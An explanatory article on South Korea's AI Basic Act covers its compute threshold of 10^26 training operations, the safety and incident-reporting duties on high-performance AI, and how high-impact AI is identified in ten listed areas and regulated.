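# South Korea's AI Basic Act: regulating AI by training compute and by area of use

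## What the law is and the three kinds of AI it regulates

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national framework law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. Its full English title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust; the same Korean word is translated as either "basic" or "framework". It is the second comprehensive AI law in the world, after the European Union's AI Act. The Act provides public support for the Korean AI industry and places duties on firms that supply three kinds of AI: systems that generate content, systems trained with a very large amount of computation, and systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending, health care and energy. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") drafts the detailed rules and enforces them.

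Article 1 gives the law's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). More of the text is about competitiveness. The official English headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) list 46 articles, and 17 of them form a chapter on technology and industry, which covers research, training data, help for small firms, start-ups, AI clusters and data centres. Only six articles, 31 to 36, deal with what firms must do about the risks of their systems, and under the one on impact assessment, firms are only asked to make an effort.

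*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that Korean lawmakers often say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is about promoting AI. A count of the Act's headings supports that figure only if everything other than a duty or a penalty counts as promotion, including definitions and committee procedure. The industry chapter alone accounts for a little over a third of the headings.

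### From 19 bills to one law

Legislators first introduced a general AI bill in July 2020, but it made no progress for four years. The National Assembly that began its term in 2024 soon had many competing proposals. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the parties agreed to merge 19 of them, and the combined bill cleared the science and ICT committee on 26 November 2024 and the judiciary committee on 17 December. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Although President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law that month and the Assembly had impeached him, the bill drew overwhelming support from both sides, as law professor Kyoungjin Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, to take effect on 22 January 2026.

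The ministry needed that year to prepare the enforcement decree, a presidential decree that sets the details the Act leaves open. Lee reports that it missed its target of publishing a draft by the end of June 2025. On 8 September it took a first draft to the National AI Strategy Committee, a body under the president, and on 17 September it released drafts of the lower rules and opened a public survey. The formal public comment period ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December. Two days later, the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and it rejected requests to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), and the Act and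 decree took effect the next day. Firms therefore had the final text only one day before it applied to them, though it probably surprised few of them. The Assembly and the ministry have both continued to amend their texts since.

### Which rules bind

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the September drafts, describes the regime's four layers of rules. The National Assembly passes the Act, and the president issues the decree, which ranks below it. The minister then issues notices under the decree, which add detailed criteria, procedures and deadlines. Below the notices are the ministry's guidelines, which use examples and forms to explain how it interprets the other three layers.

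The rule on very large systems is spread across four documents. Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on systems above a threshold of training computation and leaves that threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. A notice sets the deadlines for reporting to the ministry, and a guideline describes several ways to estimate how many operations a training run used.

The Act, the decree and the notices bind firms, but the guidelines do not. English commentary can mislead readers on this point. The lawyer Andrew Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, describes both the decree and the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding (Eichen), which is true only of the guidelines. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter on AI and the content industry from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists five guidelines, which cover transparency, safety, judging whether a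 system is high-impact, the duties of those who supply high-impact systems, and impact assessment. A firm that follows them knows how the ministry is likely to treat it, but a court could still read the Act differently.

### Who has duties, at home and abroad

The Act defines an AI system as an AI-based system that, for a given objective and with some degree of autonomy and adaptability, infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real or virtual environments. This covers film recommenders as well as large language models. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, urges the Assembly to narrow the term to systems that pose new governance problems. In practice, the broad definition does less harm than one might fear, because almost all the duties apply only to narrower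 categories.

Those duties apply to AI developers and AI-using business operators. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others. An AI-using business operator, which some English texts call the "deployer", offers products or services using AI from a developer. Shin & Kim's newsletter gives Naver, the Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn, a Korean company that runs a writing service on AI models, as an example of an AI-using business operator. One firm can be both. Eichen explains that, under the guidelines, "developing" includes modifying a system in a way that significantly affects its performance, and a firm that outsources the work may still count as the developer if it controls the design closely enough. Public bodies can be operators too. The Act does not cover AI that is solely for national defence or security.

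A user is someone who receives an AI product or service, and users have no duties. In Shin & Kim's example, a person who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and publishes them is a user, even if they do it as a business. A user is different from an affected person, who is someone an AI system helps make a decision about. For example, a job applicant whom a recruiter screens with AI is an affected person but may never use the system.

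Under Article 4, the Act applies to foreign firms, even if they have no local office, when their activities abroad affect the South Korean market or users in South Korea. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* says the Act may reach further than the EU's law, since an indirect effect on the Korean market could be enough even if the system is not on sale there.

Fewer foreign firms have to appoint a domestic representative, a person or company with a Korean address who deals with the ministry for them. Article 36 applies only to operators without an address or place of business in the country, and the decree adds tests of size, any one of which is enough:

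- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. A smaller firm must also appoint a representative once the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. The stricter November draft would have required one from any firm that the ministry asked for data after an incident. The representative submits safety reports, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures required for high-impact systems.

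### Generative, high-performance and high-impact AI

Generative AI produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. High-performance AI is the usual name for systems under the safety duty in Article 32. The decree identifies these systems first by cumulative training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train them, and then by further conditions. High-impact AI means systems that are used in an area listed in Article 2(4) of the Act and may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

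The names for these kinds of AI vary, especially for high-performance AI. The systems under Article 32 appear as "large-scale AI" in Shin & Kim's English guide to the decree, "large-scale advanced AI" in the American export guide and "frontier AI" in Eichen's article. The duties on these systems make up the law's compute track, and the duties on high-impact AI make up its high-impact track.

The categories overlap. A large language model is generative, and it may also be high-performance if it was trained with enough compute. A firm that builds a loan-screening service on it may be supplying high-impact AI. The Act requires very little for AI outside all three categories. An operator must review in advance whether its product is high-impact, but if the product is neither high-impact nor generative, the operator has few other duties.

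Generative AI as such is subject only to disclosure duties, under Article 31. The operator that provides the service must tell users beforehand that it runs on AI, which also applies to high-impact AI, and must label the output as AI-generated. The label on ordinary output can be visible or machine-readable, such as a watermark, but an operator that uses a machine-readable label must also tell users once in readable form. Deepfakes, meaning sounds, images or video that are hard to tell from reality, need a label that users clearly recognise, and for video the guidelines call for a logo throughout. Artistic works may carry a less obtrusive label. A notice in the interface is enough for output that stays inside a service, such as a game or a chatbot, but output that users can download or share must itself carry the label. None of these duties apply where the use of AI is obvious or where the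 operator uses it only for its own internal business.

### What a FLOP counts

The compute track counts floating-point operations, or FLOPs, a unit that many accounts of the Act get wrong. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The decree's figure of 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is the total number of these steps over the stages of training.

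Engineers also use "FLOPS", with a capital S, for floating-point operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. Korean readers often see this sense, as in the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Provides High-Performance Computing Resources to 1,000 Companies*, which correctly uses it for the capacity of computers that the ministry lends out. Some texts about the Act confuse the two senses. The English version of the ministry's press release on the November draft, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", while the attachment to the same release gives it as a total number of operations. Eichen also writes "per second", and a footnote in Lee defines FLOPs as a measure of speed.

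Some arithmetic shows why only the total makes sense. The Asia Business Daily, in a report on a government computing plan, equates 10^18 operations per second with about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need a hundred million installations of that size to reach it, or some three trillion chips, and the rule could never apply to anyone. Taken as a total, it is within reach of one such installation:

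10^26 operations ÷ 10^18 operations per second = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years.

A real training run would take much less time than that, because AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which the same chips can do many times faster.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate an operator it suspects of breaching the disclosure duties, the safety duties for high-performance AI or the duties for high-impact AI. It can demand data, inspect premises and examine business records. The draft decree let the ministry decline to investigate where it already had enough evidence or where a complainant had improper motives. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the operator to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

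For most duties, an operator is fined only if it ignores an order. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), a Korea Herald article, describes fines this way, but Shin & Kim's guide and the Future of Privacy Forum both list two breaches that lead directly to a fine.

| Breach | The ministry's first sanction |
|---|---|
| No advance notice to users that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
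| No domestic representative where Article 36 requires one | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No label on AI-generated output | Corrective order |
| Failure to meet the safety duties for high-performance AI | Corrective order |
| Failure to meet the duties for high-impact AI | Corrective order |
| Disobeying a corrective order | Fine of up to 30 million won |

In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. Lee argues that the Act would do nothing for the people in the pictures and would expose xAI to a fine of at most 30 million won for leaving off the label. If Shin & Kim describe the sanctions correctly, xAI would first receive an order and would owe nothing if it complied.

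The Act's duties have applied in full since 22 January 2026, but for now the ministry is holding off on most enforcement. In November 2025 it promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. By the time the Act took effect, it had extended the promise to investigations, which it will open only in exceptional cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

It is less clear whether corrective orders are also on hold. Shin & Kim include them among the measures the ministry has postponed, whereas Eichen warns firms that the ministry can still issue them. The two accounts can be reconciled. The grace period is a ministry policy, and Article 40 still gives the ministry the power to make orders, but an order normally follows an investigation, and the ministry has said it will rarely start one. Officials told reporters in January that they might extend the grace period, depending on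 market conditions and how international standards develop. In July 2026 Lee still treated an extension beyond January 2027 as an open question, and argued instead for a phased timetable with higher penalties.

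## How the compute track works

According to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, Article 32 of the Act, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", applies to operators whose AI systems were trained with more computing power than a level set by presidential decree. Those operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. They must also have a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The article leaves the detailed methods to a ministerial notice.

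Compute is the only test in the article itself. Kim and Hong (2026), in *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the Act uses the word "safety" in several provisions but leaves it out of the definitions in Article 2, so the scope of the safety duty is unclear.

### The figure in successive drafts

*Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a bulletin from the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, reports that the ministry's September 2025 drafts included two notices. Baker Botts says the one on safety defined the systems in scope, using a threshold of "generally" 10^26 operations and additional criteria about risk.

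That account is unclear about how the threshold and the criteria worked together. In one passage, the notice uses both. In another, the duties apply to systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, which could include a system that had used far less compute. It is also unclear whether the threshold appeared only in the notice. If it did, that would be hard to reconcile with the Act, which says the decree sets the level.

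The November draft was clearer on both points. It put 10^26 in Article 23 of the decree, and the Ministry of Science and ICT said that even systems above that number would face further conditions, based on the state of the technology and the level of risk. The ministry said it had considered foreign thresholds and advances in AI when choosing the number.

The final text, Presidential Decree No. 36053, appears to have kept this design. Yoo reported in December that safety duties were among the main subjects of the public comments, but the ministry planned no major changes. Seven months after the decree took effect, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, listed the same conditions as the November design in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial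 Intelligence in South Korea*, also lists them.

The safety rule was Article 23 in the November draft but is probably Article 24 in the decree in force. In the draft it came directly after the transparency rule, which has moved from Article 22 to Article 23, according to Shin & Kim's citation of the decree.

In May 2026 the ministry proposed amendments to the decree, to take effect on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes in areas such as public procurement and disadvantaged groups' access to AI. The compute threshold seems to be unchanged, since BSA still gave it as 10^26 on 24 August.

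### The conditions beyond compute

A system comes under Article 32 only if all of the following are true:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
- its developer built it, and its operator runs it, with the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of widespread and significant effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

BSA attributes all these conditions to the decree. The Act left only the level of compute to be set by decree, so the decree added the conditions on technology and effects, which narrow the duty.

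Accounts of the compute track often leave out the conditions other than compute. Cooley, an American law firm, wrote of the draft decree that systems trained with 10^26 operations "are designated as high-performance AI", and mentioned no further test. Even BSA, whose letter says that a system must fulfil every condition, writes on the next page that any AI above the compute threshold will be in scope.

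The condition on effects is also slightly ambiguous. BSA's wording lists life, physical safety "and" fundamental rights, while Eichen's uses "or". If a system had to threaten all three, the condition would not cover one that enabled mass surveillance but injured nobody. Eichen's version is probably the intended meaning, because few systems would threaten all three at once.

The developer must first judge whether its system meets the conditions. This makes sense for compute, because only the developer has the training records. Judging whether a system uses the most advanced technology is much harder. None of the published accounts gives a benchmark or list of models for that condition, and a model that was among the best at its release may be ordinary two years later. The condition could therefore exempt older models from the duty as large training runs become common, but it is unclear whether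 a developer may stop its risk management when competitors overtake it.

A developer unsure whether its system counts as high-performance AI also has less help than a supplier of high-impact AI. Article 33 of the Act sets up a procedure for asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact, but the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute show no equivalent for high-performance AI. If the ministry disagrees with a developer's judgement, it can investigate under Article 40 and order the developer to comply, and a court could then review the order. Few cases are likely to get that far during the grace period.

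It is also unclear whether the conditions apply to models or to systems. A model is the trained network, while a system combines one or more models with other software for a particular use. The Act refers to systems, but training compute is a property of a model. BSA notes that one language model can be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots, and asks the ministry to attach the duty to models. The guidelines place the duty on the developer that trained the AI, so most firms that build an app on someone else's model would not bear it under either reading. The difference matters more to the model's developer, which needs to know whether to assess and report on one model or on every product that contains it.

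### What counts as training compute

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, more selective dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. They may later resume training to add a language or update the model's knowledge.

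Under Article 3(2) of the draft safety notice on which BSA commented in August 2026, the compute total includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". The developer may leave out computation that did not substantially improve the AI's capabilities. A training run that crashed and had to start again would be an obvious candidate for exclusion. BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution, which could matter for models near the threshold. For instance, a developer might run hundreds of small experiments to choose its training settings. These experiments improve the final model without changing its parameters, and the draft does not make clear whether they count.

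Running the finished model for its users is not training, so it should not count, however much computation it takes.

The September guidelines offered three ways of measuring the total, according to Baker Botts: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. A log-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. For 30,000 such chips, the time to reach the threshold is:

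10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 96 days.

A developer that left out the 40 per cent and multiplied the same 96 days by the chips' advertised speed would get 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure.

### A worked example

Theoretical estimation needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. The standard formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

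Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For every token, the model makes its prediction using about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to show whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

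Suppose that a developer trains a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 15 × 10^12 tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

The model is at 90 per cent of the threshold, and Article 32 does not apply. The developer then continues training with a further 20 per cent of the original compute, equivalent to another 3 × 10^12 tokens:

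9 × 10^25 + 1.8 × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

The model passed the threshold a little over halfway through the extra training, after about 1.7 × 10^12 more tokens. Although no single stage of training reached 10^26, the developer takes on the full set of duties if the system also meets the conditions on technology and effects.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters. If only a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the original training run would come to 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Two models of the same advertised size can therefore differ widely in the compute that counts toward the threshold.

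### Synthetic data, distillation and merged models

The phrase "any training-related computation" is broad, but the clauses BSA quotes do not mention several common techniques that use computation outside the main training run.

One of these is synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model is not corrected afterwards. If the developer in the example had used a second trillion-parameter model to write 6 × 10^12 of its training tokens, generating them would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Added to the original 9 × 10^25, this makes 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold. The extra operations count only if generating data is a form of "data pre-processing". The phrase could be read that way, but a developer could also argue that it means cleaning and sorting existing data.

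Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training then strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating these attempts can use a large share of the computation. The case for counting that computation is stronger than for synthetic data bought from elsewhere, because the attempts are more closely tied to training.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", makes the uncertainty much larger. A student with 10^11 parameters that trains on 10^13 tokens uses 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold. If the teacher's training took 2 × 10^26 operations and also counted, the student's total would be about twice the threshold. Counting the teacher's compute would catch small models that have learned much of a large model's ability. It would also require the student's developer to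 know how much compute the teacher used, which the teacher's owner may keep secret.

Developers can merge models by combining their parameters. Suppose two versions of a model share 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, and each has another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of separate fine-tuning. Each version has used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. A merged model has used 1.1 × 10^26 if the shared training counts once and 1.9 × 10^26 if it counts twice. Both totals exceed the threshold, even though merging itself takes almost no computation. Counting the shared training once seems the more natural reading of "cumulative".

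### What the developer must do

The Act sets out the safety duties in general terms, and the ministry's guidelines add most of the detail. According to Eichen's summary of the guidelines, a developer needs a risk management programme and an incident response system.

In the programme's first step, the developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system behave badly. It must document its findings and update them every quarter.

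The developer then assesses how severe, likely and frequent each risk is, and how far it can manage that risk. The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. A large laboratory could arrange that fairly easily, but a smaller developer may have few qualified people who did not work on the model.

The developer first addresses the most severe and likely risks. Each mitigation plan needs approval under a set process, with stricter requirements for greater risks. After taking a measure, the developer must repeat the assessment to confirm that it worked. For example, if red-teamers found that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack, the developer would have to test the model again after adding a filter.

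As part of its incident response system, a firm must define what counts as a safety incident and monitor for incidents and early signs of them. A dedicated team, independent of the firm's commercial interests, must handle incidents under written procedures that cover every stage of the response, including the review afterwards. Everyone involved in the AI system's life cycle must be trained in those procedures.

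A firm with an existing safety programme would find much of this familiar. Baker Botts found that the September drafts mapped their requirements to the EU's AI Act, Korean standards and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. BSA wants the ministry to expressly accept a firm's existing incident procedures where they follow established cybersecurity standards.

Only part of this is strictly binding. A developer with no process for assessing risk breaches Article 32 itself, but one that updates its assessment every six months departs from a guideline and could argue that it has still met the Act's requirement.

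### Deadlines for reports and filings

The guidelines and the draft notice contain the same deadlines for reporting incidents. The guidelines also specify when a developer must file the results of its safety measures.

| What the developer sends to the ministry | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report that an incident has occurred | 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Report on the initial response | 7 days after the first report |
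| Report on the cause, the harm and the remedy | 15 days after the first report |
| Documents on its risk management and incident response | 3 months after determining that the system meets the conditions |
| Updated documents | 1 month after a modification increases risk or the developer discovers new risks |

The 7-day and 15-day deadlines both run from the date of the first report, according to the Korean version of BSA's letter. English summaries are less clear about when the 15 days begin. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 June and reports it on 2 June, its report on the response is due by 9 June and its final report by 17 June.

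The incident deadlines have become stricter. The September draft set a seven-day limit for serious incidents, according to Baker Botts. The same draft required annual submissions after the initial filing, but these do not appear in Eichen's account of the final guidelines.

The notice that would make these deadlines binding was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. Developers are already legally required to submit results, but until the ministry issues the notice, the deadlines come only from guidelines. BSA has asked the ministry to delay the notice until a working group finishes reviewing the Act. The ministry set up the group in March 2026, and BSA, which takes part in it, expects it to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion.

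The definition of an incident is also unsettled. According to Eichen's summary, the guidelines define it as an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. His examples include illegal output, unintended exposure of personal data and loss of control over the system. The draft notice instead covers any case in which a risk is "actually realized", or there is serious harm to public safety, because of a malfunction or similar cause. In that wording, "serious" applies only to public safety. Fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, equality, reputation and property, so a chatbot might cause a reportable incident by revealing one person's address.

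BSA warns that such a broad definition could lead developers to assess fewer risks, because a risk they never listed cannot count as an incident. The concern seems reasonable, though a developer that left out an obvious risk would be breaching its duty to identify risks. BSA proposes limiting incidents to specified harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage. This would make the rule clearer but exclude most violations of fundamental rights, which the decree expressly includes among the effects that bring a system into scope. The ministry could avoid much of the problem by adding the word "significant" from the guidelines to the notice.

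The draft also does not define when a developer becomes "aware" of an incident. It could be when the developer first suspects one, has good reason to believe one has occurred, or confirms it, and these points may be days apart. BSA wants the reporting period to start only on confirmation. This would prevent false alarms, but a developer could delay its report by investigating slowly. The firm running the service will often see an incident first, so the developer may hear of it late. The draft does not make clear which of them must report.

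### When a modifier takes on the duties

The duties normally belong to the developer that trained the AI, and a firm that only uses it has none under Article 32. This changes if the firm modifies the AI substantially. Eichen takes these examples of a substantial modification from the guidelines:

- retraining at least a third of the parameters;
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risk profile;
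- changing the architecture;
- integrating the system with high-impact AI;
- changing where or how it is deployed so that its use expands.

His article has "retaining" a third of the parameters, probably a misprint for "retraining", since a firm that retains all of a model's parameters hasn't modified it.

If the one-third test refers to retraining, it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Ordinary full fine-tuning would meet the test because it adjusts nearly all the parameters, even if it uses only a few thousand examples and barely affects the model's behaviour. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that needs less compute, would not meet it, because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, often less than 1 per cent as many. Yet it can remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. The example about risk profile covers that change,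 so a firm should not rely on the fraction alone.

Under Article 3(1)2 of the draft notice, a firm that brings an AI into scope by substantially modifying it takes on every duty in Article 32. BSA objects that this firm may know the least about the model. It would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the data, design or test results, while the original developer would have no duties because its model was below the threshold.

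Compute alone will rarely produce that result. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, which would push the model over the threshold only if it was already within 0.006 per cent of it. The 20 per cent of further training in that example would occupy 30,000 H100 chips for about 17 days, and a typical user of someone else's model does not have those resources.

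BSA's objection is stronger when the modification changes the risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for a narrow scientific purpose and reasonably concludes that it could not have widespread effects on people. Another firm then adapts it for hospitals across the country. The compute has hardly changed, but the adapted system may now meet the condition on effects, and the second firm would owe the full set of duties for a model whose training it never saw. BSA would limit that firm's duties to the risks its own changes create. However, Article 32 would then require nobody to assess the risks from the original training, unless the ministry also required the first developer to share what it knows.

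## How the high-impact track works and where the two tracks meet

Whether a system falls on the compute track depends largely on how its developer trained it. A system qualifies for the high-impact track because of where people use it and how it could affect them, regardless of training compute, so even a program small enough to run on a laptop can qualify.

### The ten areas

Article 2(4) of the Act lists ten areas. Shortened from the translation by Georgetown's CSET, they are:

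- the supply of energy;
- the production of drinking water;
- systems for providing and using health care;
- the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones;
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities;
- the analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as those in hiring and lending;
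- the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
- decisions by government and public institutions that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a public service or collecting its costs;
- the assessment of pupils in early childhood, primary and secondary education.

An eleventh item lets the president add areas by decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The government does not seem to have used this power. The ministry's guideline on the duties of high-impact operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), lists only the ten areas. In an August column for the news site iNews24, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo still told firms to check their systems against ten areas.

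Most of the items borrow their definitions from older laws. "Energy", for example, has the meaning it has in the Energy Act, so it is fairly easy to tell what that area covers. The item on rights and obligations has no such definition, and the words "such as" leave it open to decisions beyond hiring and lending. Lee Geun-woo considers it the broadest item in practice and suggests that it could cover promotions, staff appraisals and insurance underwriting. It might also cover a university's use of AI to mark exams, since the item on education stops at secondary school.

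The area depends on what the AI is used for, not on the firm's industry. Lee Geun-woo gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI. Making car parts is not on the list, but hiring is, so the screening tool falls in a listed area. If an electricity company drafts its advertisements with AI, that system is not in the energy area because it plays no part in supplying energy.

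### The two-step test

The ministry published guidelines on identifying high-impact AI on 22 January 2026 and revised them a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. An operator first checks whether people will use the system in a listed area and, if so, whether it could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The system is high-impact only if it meets both conditions.

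The second question in this test comes from the Act. In CSET's translation, the definition of high-impact AI covers only systems with "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights". The ministry added the factors for answering that question. Eichen instead presents the whole test as the ministry's, because he reads the Act's wording as suggesting that all AI in the listed areas is high-impact.

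Those factors differ by area, and lawyers summarise them differently. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), which covers that autumn's draft, reduces them to the nature of the rights at stake and how much the AI increases the risk to them. Lee Geun-woo lists how many people a risk affects, how serious and frequent it is, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person is actually involved. For decisions about individuals, Eichen adds whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a small loan, they may get it from another bank the next day, which would count against high-impact status.

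In the draft, the ministry also wanted firms to consider a system's positive effects and social acceptability. These factors don't fit well with the definition, which depends on how much harm a system could do. For example, a triage system that saves many lives could still cause deaths.

Human review comes up in many of the areas. Eichen explains that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the substance of its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the person merely approves whatever it produces. Firms can therefore use review by a competent person to keep a system off the high-impact track. They cannot rely on this completely, because the Act's definition does not mention human review, and a court could find that a system has the potential to affect people's rights even though someone checks its work.

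In some areas, human review does not affect whether a system counts as high-impact. A medical device's status depends on its class under a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, so software that analyzes scans would presumably keep the same status even if a radiologist checked every one.

### Reviewing a system and asking the ministry

Article 33 requires an operator to review whether its system is high-impact before offering the product or service, and the operator is responsible for getting the answer right. It may then ask the ministry to confirm the answer. This step is optional, and the ministry explains in its operator guideline that a firm that has concluded its system is high-impact can carry out the high-impact duties without asking.

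The ministry opened an online channel for these requests on the day the Act took effect. According to Lee Geun-woo, the ministry instructs firms to apply only if they have reviewed the system themselves and still need confirmation. The firm files overviews of the product or service and of the training data, among other documents. A reply takes considerable time and the ministry can extend the period, so a firm that wants one needs to plan its launch around the wait. The ministry and specialist agencies also run a support desk that gives free advice, though its staff will not decide whether a system is high-impact.

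Eichen notes that the ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. A firm told that its system is not high-impact could reasonably expect the ministry to leave it alone, but a job applicant who sued the firm could still argue that the answer was wrong.

A firm that concludes its system is not high-impact also needs to keep a record of that conclusion. Lee Geun-woo thinks many firms overlook this, and that they cannot prove they carried out the review without a note of which area they considered and why they found no significant effect. The penalty for skipping the review is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of breaches that the ministry can investigate under Article 40 includes failures to meet the high-impact duties but not a failure to review. A firm that skips the review is therefore mainly at risk if its system turns out to be high-impact and it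 has not met those duties.

### The duties and who carries them

Operators of high-impact AI must tell users about it in advance, and Article 34 adds five continuing duties. They must manage risk, be ready to explain results, protect users, keep the system under human oversight, and document what they have done. The National AI Strategy Committee can add other measures.

Both developers and AI-using business operators have all five duties, but the work differs because each controls a different part of the system's life. The main points, from the operator guideline and Eichen, are these:

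| Duty | AI developer | AI-using business operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and treat risks in the design, data, training and testing, and share the records | Find and treat risks in actual use, and update the list from complaints and incidents |
| Explanation | Document how the system works, its limits and its training data | Publish how users can get an explanation, and provide it |
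| User protection | Collect data lawfully, design against errors and attacks, and test | Test in the real setting, monitor, and let users object, complain and seek compensation |
| Human oversight | Define when a person should step in, and build alerts and an emergency stop | Keep the ability to pause or disable the system, and teach users its limits |
| Documentation | Keep evidence of these measures for five years | Keep evidence of these measures for five years |

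The five headings bind operators, but much of the detail under them does not. Article 34(2) only lets the minister recommend that operators follow the notice on high-impact AI, even though notices are normally binding and this one uses "must" throughout. An operator that managed its risks in some other way could therefore argue that it had complied with the Act.

Article 27 of the decree sets firmer requirements. An operator must keep its evidence for five years and must publish, on its website or at its premises, the main points of its plans for risk management, explanation and user protection. It must also publish the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. The operator may leave trade secrets out of what it publishes.

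The duty to explain goes only as far as is technically possible, and operators decide what users need to know. The ministry suggests explaining individual decisions where they affect someone's rights, and describing the system in general terms where the effects are small. If a fully automated decision significantly affects someone's rights, they can demand an explanation under the older Personal Information Protection Act. They can also refuse the decision under that law, and the AI Basic Act gives no comparable right.

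The Act's user protections leave a gap when the people at risk are not users. The ministry notes that if AI in a nuclear plant fails, the public is more likely to suffer than the plant's operators. It advises firms to design their protections around affected persons in such cases, but concedes that this goes beyond the meaning of the Act.

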